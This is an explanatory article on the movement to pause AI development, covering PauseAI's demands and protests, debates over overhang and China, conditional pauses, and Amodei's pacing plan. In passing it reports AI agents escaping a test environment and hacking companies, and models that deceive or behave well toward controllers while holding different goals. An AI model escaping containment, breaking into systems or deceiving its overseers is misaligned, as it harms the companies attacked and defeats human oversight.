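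Companies have released many models more capable than GPT-4 since PauseAI chose this limit. The proposal has no rule for withdrawing them beyond a general requirement that deployed models have no dangerous capabilities. Taken literally, it would let companies keep running models that met this requirement but forbid them to train new ones as good. Campaigners now tend to make a demand that is easier to explain. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. This would set the limit at the present frontier and so allow every existing model that the original limit was meant to prevent.

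PauseAI also wants to ban training on copyrighted material and to make developers liable for crimes committed with their systems. In the longer term, it would consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting advances in computer hardware, for the same reasons as MIRI. It urges the United States, or California alone, to pause immediately, but concedes that no country will pause for long while its rivals continue.

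### From Brussels to Stockholm

The early protests were tiny. In May 2023, two campaigners stood outside Google DeepMind's London offices in what they called the start of a worldwide fightback, according to Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*. One of them was Miller. Protests in several countries followed on 21 October, and on 1 November PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit. In May 2024, it held protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul. The protests had spread but were still small, and as late as spring 2025 no PauseAI UK protest had drawn fifty people.

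The group returned to DeepMind in June 2025 for what was then its biggest protest. On 28 February 2026, it joined Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's existing harms, to march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly, as DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already done in principle. The marchers had many other concerns. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that they often brought up data centres and water use, and that there were illustrators at the march who feared for their livelihoods. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) thought the mood was thoughtful and not hostile to technology, but Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, was much less impressed.

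Interest rose sharply in September 2026. There were reports of AI agents hacking companies, and the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot, and the group protested outside Downing Street. PauseAI's rally in Berlin that month was one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026).

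The autumn protests targeted governments more than companies. The French chapter called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese embassy to demand an international treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The organisers chose the date because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in China the following week, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*.

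A week later, on 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street. One placard called AI the stupidest way to die, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported that most of the marchers were young and that one compared a ban on superintelligence to the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. PauseAI described the march as its largest rally so far, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). The Swedish chapter demonstrated in Stockholm on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

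| Protest | Attendance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, May 2023 | 2 | Miller, speaking to Foot |
| London, June 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| London, 28 February 2026 | 100 at the opening rally | Evans |
| | 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer |
| | "Thousands" | Volunteer, Extinction Rebellion UK |
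| London, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds | Anadolu Ajansı |
| | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills |
| Stockholm, 5 December 2026 | Several hundred | Techkoll, citing the news site Omni |

The February estimates are compatible, because people came and went during the day, except for "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong. The November estimate of 1,000 is less reliable because it may come from the organisers.

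### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK has claimed that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. If *N*₀ people come to one protest, the number at another protest *t* months later should then be

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/7)

At the growth rate the group claimed, 300 people on 28 February would become about 710 on 21 November. If 1,000 came, growth was faster than that, with attendance doubling in about five months. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. With Pull the Plug's estimate of 500, doubling took nearly nine months. PauseAI estimates that it supplied only half of the February crowd, and if it started from 150 people of its own, doubling took just over three months.

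Miller has said that the seven-month figure is rough. He attributed the unusually small protest in February 2025 to having spent less time organising it, so the numbers partly reflect the organisers' effort. The September surge followed a run of alarming news, which a steady curve would not have predicted.

PauseAI UK hopes that a march of a million people will one day force the prime minister to open talks on a global pause. Growing from 300 people to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or nearly seven years at the claimed rate. PauseAI UK does not expect to get there by steady growth alone, and imagines a serious but survivable AI disaster bringing huge numbers onto the streets at once.

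### The DeepMind letter and Parliament

PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour concerns Google DeepMind. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in testing their models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. PauseAI called this a broken promise. After the June protest, it published an open letter to Hassabis, signed by 63 British politicians. TIME broke the story in August and established that DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before its release.

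DeepMind gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The pressure may have helped, but DeepMind may have planned this anyway. Even if the letter was decisive, it secured an earlier safety test and did not slow the model's development.

Several of the politicians who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The group believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of the three, Iqbal Mohamed, also tabled the group's suggested amendment to a cyber security bill. Only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords attended PauseAI UK's screening in Parliament of a documentary about a vetoed Californian AI safety bill.

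Britain still had no law specifically on AI in October 2026, according to a House of Commons Library report cited by CiudadCCS. Political interest has grown. In September, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. His deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government should "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology. But neither Britain nor any other country where PauseAI campaigns has adopted a pause.

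### Polls and turnout

Far more people support restrictions on AI in polls than protest for them. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of Britons endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). That would be about 33 million adults. If 1,000 people marched in November 2026, that was about one marcher for every 33,000 supporters.

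PauseAI cites surveys that put American support for a pause at between 64% and 69%. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Those 64% did not necessarily support a pause, since some might have preferred safety tests or stricter liability to a halt in training.

Joining a march also takes much more time than agreeing with a pollster, and one more person makes little difference to a march. Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign and now leads PauseAI Germany, used to think that other people would deal with it if anybody were foolish enough to build an uncontrollable machine, Walsroder Zeitung reported. Many of those who support a ban in polls may be making the same assumption.

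### Stop AI, Pull the Plug and Freeze AI

Stop AI, founded in San Francisco in 2024, is the group whose fears are closest to PauseAI's, but its methods differ. It seeks a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, while PauseAI rejects lawbreaking as well as violence. Stop AI's founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, had been involved in PauseAI until Elmore, in her words, "kicked them out" over tactics.

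Pull the Plug accepts nonviolent protest too, but its main concern is what AI is doing now. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in late 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI should develop. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and environmental damage among its complaints. An assembly might choose either a pause or continued development under stricter rules.

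Another new organisation, Irreplaceable, organised the "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded the group that August. The walkout included rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The protesters wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI. Their freeze could therefore end once Congress passed a law, whereas PauseAI's pause would continue until developers could show that their systems were safe.

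### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

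PauseAI condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore added that the server was separate from PauseAI US's own channels. Moreno-Gama had also visited Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI had already faced questions in November 2025, when callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

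Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed extremism, as happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to breaking machines.

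PauseAI's denial of membership does not fully answer Weiss-Blatt, whose argument is about the message. Some volunteers are very afraid. A British student who has put her degree on hold told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that AI could cause extinction within two years and that she cries about it several times a week. But she has responded by handing out leaflets and helping to organise a lawful protest. One attack cannot show whether groups like PauseAI push more people towards violence than they draw away from it.

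### Does protest help the cause?

Studies of other movements suggest that large, peaceful protests can change politics. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American towns where it rained during the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 with towns where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so they could attribute later differences to the rallies. More people protested in the dry towns, and Republican candidates won more votes there the following year. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s increased support for the Democrats in nearby areas, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans.

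This research supports PauseAI's insistence on staying within the law, but is less useful for judging the movement's prospects. The Tea Party drew hundreds of thousands of people and had a major party to vote for, whereas PauseAI is far smaller and deliberately non-partisan.

To grow, PauseAI may need allies who care about other things. Research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggests that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. But a broad coalition can obscure the demand for a pause. One participant in the February march, writing in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, felt that the event had been mostly about disliking billionaire technology bosses and was unsure whether attending had been right. PauseAI UK thinks having its main demand in its name protects it from this drift.

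There is little sign so far that the protests or the April attack have discredited the wider cause. Six months after the attack, AP-NORC found most Americans uneasy about the speed of AI, although it did not ask their views of the protesters. There is also little evidence that the protests created this unease. The warnings and hacking incidents of September 2026 brought PauseAI UK far more supporters in a fortnight than its own marches had in three years. The group, which had expected something like this, sees AI progress as the main cause of its growth and its own job as organising people who are already worried.

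## Would a pause do more harm than good?

Some of the people most worried about AI think a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. They took part in a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Summarising the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander noted that nobody would defend the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed it. Most thought labs would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

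Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, feared that a temporary pause might never end. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted governments to halt frontier training until they had an agency to vet new models, as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop. Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, urged campaigners to take their case to the public, since most people in Western countries already disliked AI.

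Manheim concluded afterwards that the participants differed mainly in their predictions, not their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused hardware and methods that builds up during a pause. Belrose argued that labs would use it all at once when the pause ended, so AI would jump ahead without the smaller steps that let developers find and fix faults. The argument assumes that hardware and methods keep improving during the pause and that the pause ends suddenly.

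Belrose assumed that the price-performance of hardware doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years, but only about 1.15 times as much after six months.

Over a short pause, better training methods matter more than gains in price-performance. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, six months of better methods would add a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Combined with price-performance, the factor is 2.8. GPT-4 took about sixty times as much computation as GPT-3, so the jump after a six-month pause would be far smaller than that one. Price-performance leaves out the extra chips companies might buy while they waited, so the true overhang could be larger.

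A pause of several years is a more serious case. Regulators could lift it by raising the compute threshold gradually. Belrose doubted they would manage this, because rivals outside the pause would be catching up and politicians would want to end it quickly. Governments could also prevent much of the overhang by restricting research into chips and training methods, as PauseAI would consider doing, but these are the kind of restrictions that inspectors find hardest to enforce.

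The same chips and methods would probably have arrived without a pause, so an overhang makes progress more sudden but doesn't make AI more capable by a given date. Whether the delay is worth the more sudden progress depends on how much safety researchers can do with the extra time.

### Less careful developers and China

Belrose expected a pause in only some countries to reward the least careful developers. Labs could secretly rent hardware abroad, researchers who cared little about safety could work remotely for foreign companies, and other governments could invest heavily to overtake the countries that had stopped.

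PauseAI answers on its website that its treaty would bind China too, and that China would want one if it could be sure everyone else was stopping. In the forum debate, Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. Manheim replied that treaties had still limited their spread, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. But he later conceded that Monroe had shown a full moratorium to be harder than he had thought.

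Without a treaty, the risk of a pause depends on how much time the United States could lose without falling behind China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The speedup is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers cannot divide all their work into parallel experiments. Parrack concluded that the United States could slow down, let China close some of the gap and still match China's research speed with a fraction of American chips.

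This is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping. A lab that did no research into more capable models would lose ground however many chips it owned, and the advantage in chips would shrink if export controls failed.

A slowdown in America might slow China as well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, and that the methods they could steal would be less advanced if America slowed down. If so, MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before China caught up may be too low. The gain would still be far short of the decades that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

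### Safety research without frontier models

Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Belrose thought much of the early theory, such as Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), had led them into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had anticipated something like the direction of current research.

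They also disagreed about what experiments had shown. Belrose was encouraged that developers could train models to refuse offensive requests. Others answered that a model might behave well towards the people who controlled it even if its goals differed from theirs, so good behaviour would prove little.

PauseAI would leave existing models available for study. In 2023 those were GPT-4 and its weaker rivals, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks studying them did not justify a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that slowing down to align those models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria (Amodei, 2026). He now wants to slow down because models can act as agents, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers far more to study.

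That leaves much of the case for a pause intact. If the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from, that was an objection only to the timing of the pause. But next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more, so anyone could use the same reasoning to postpone a pause forever. At some point another generation would add more danger than insight. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, added that time would still matter even if AI did most of the alignment research.

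### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on nuclear tests above ground, and to safety rules so strict that companies almost stopped building nuclear power plants in the United States for decades. If an AI pause also kept getting longer, it might collapse and release a large overhang, or governments might have to police computing ever more harshly as training a dangerous model became cheaper. Belrose thought a successful treaty would require some degree of global tyranny.

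Alexander found the fear of world dictatorship unconvincing, since treaties usually fail because countries do not sign or obey them. But he also worried about a world without advanced AI. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, and a world without it more than a 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. He still favoured short, carefully timed pauses.

Bostrom gave the argument from lost benefits a mathematical form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with a safe one that ended ageing. If *p* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy when

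(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%, but it compares launching at once with never launching, and most supporters of a pause want to launch later and more safely. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so on roughly the same assumptions, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut *p* from 10% to below about 9.3%. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's fuller models often favour moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Counting future generations would favour more caution, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

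Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, was more worried about power. He thought AI could give dictators and corporations workers more loyal than any human, and he opposed rules that would confine it to a few supposedly safe companies. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, has a similar concern about international restraint. Somebody would have to judge when AI was safe enough for development to continue, and countries might need to share their secret methods with whoever made that judgment. That would push development towards one central project, which is also what MIRI's draft treaty would lead to.

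Supporters can reply that an unrestrained race might concentrate power just as much, in whichever company or government won it. Carlsmith also argues that if opponents of all restraint admit that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive, their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks governments should at least build the ability to slow AI down, even if they hope never to use it.

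### The conditional pause

A conditional pause begins only when a model shows a specified danger, and ends when its developer shows that the danger is under control. It is the main compromise in this debate because it would come later than the pause proposed in 2023. Researchers would have stronger models to study, and the public would keep the benefits of AI in the meantime.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself to other computers. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain kinds of research and notify its rivals, who would stop related work. They would resume only when their safety precautions met agreed thresholds. In the weakest version, companies would pause voluntarily under public pressure. In stronger versions they would sign an agreement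 or share an auditor, and in the strongest the law would require them to test and pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

People who agree on the principle still face the hardest decision, which is when to pause. Alexander reasoned that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it should in theory stop just before dangerous AI arrived and wait slightly less than two years. But nobody knows exactly when dangerous AI will arrive or how large the lead is.

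Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued against a recent version of a pause in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to prove this for a very capable model, so auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that was never deployed. Westover prefers a simpler rule for now, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule is easier to check but would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.

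OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that companies will pause when the danger is obvious enough. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the pause began only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems, which tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to prevent.

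### The employees' letter

A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown became necessary.

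Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thought this careful wording had allowed so many people to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

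The signatories answered the worry about rivals by asking for an international effort. Since they proposed no immediate slowdown, their letter avoided the objections that a pause would create an overhang, delay benefits and stop researchers from training the models they wanted to study. But all these objections would apply if governments used the tools to slow development. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling", arguing that engineers with comparable doubts about a bridge would close it at once.

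### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, limits agreed between democratic governments and industry, and an attempt to coordinate with China.

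According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented. Altman had already said in July that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had also urged the labs to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

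In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be made safe.

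Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) read the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with other labs. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, noted that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's latest advance to self-improvement.

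Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The waiting period he proposed would probably gain much less time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reaches similar results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

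| Measure | Milestone delayed | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

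These estimates are rough. They all come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or from its model, so they are not independent.

Amodei's plan answers the four objections better than a general pause would, largely because it delays little. Training would continue, so little hardware would stand idle. Safety researchers could use a new model during the wait, and so could the public once it was released. A delay of about four months would fit within America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most.

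Critics who want a halt think this is far too little. Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait, repeated over six generations of models, would gain only 84 days. Even that is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if its rivals don't. The plan would not satisfy PauseAI either, because Anthropic still intends to start training its next generation of models in January.

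David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). A waiting period could help the leading labs keep their lead over challengers. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare small competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to write rules that suit itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

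In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause and likes the idea of pacing, but he thinks supporters of pacing have not agreed on what it means. He worries that policymakers might therefore rush to adopt a poor version.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to PauseAI's demand. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Reason argued that the act would criminalise existing AI ("Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...").

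If Reason is right, the bill could take away the models that safety researchers most need. A ban would prevent a sudden jump while it lasted, but an American law cannot stop developers in China, and if the ban were repealed, any overhang that had built up could cause such a jump. The bill would also give a new department great power over the technology, which is what Barnett and Pope feared. Its sponsors accept these drawbacks to prevent something they consider worse, and if other countries joined, the bill would gain far more time than Amodei's plan. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That would still go further than Amodei, who would slow the process and forbid only its fully automated form.

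### Would China join?

There are some signs that China might be willing to talk. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In September the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

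The essay's warning, published in a party journal, weakens the claim that China's leaders would never take the danger seriously, but it does not include an offer to stop. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China raced ahead anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's plan would require the United States to give up part of its lead before it knew how China would respond. Amodei would instead keep that lead and tighten the export controls that protect it.
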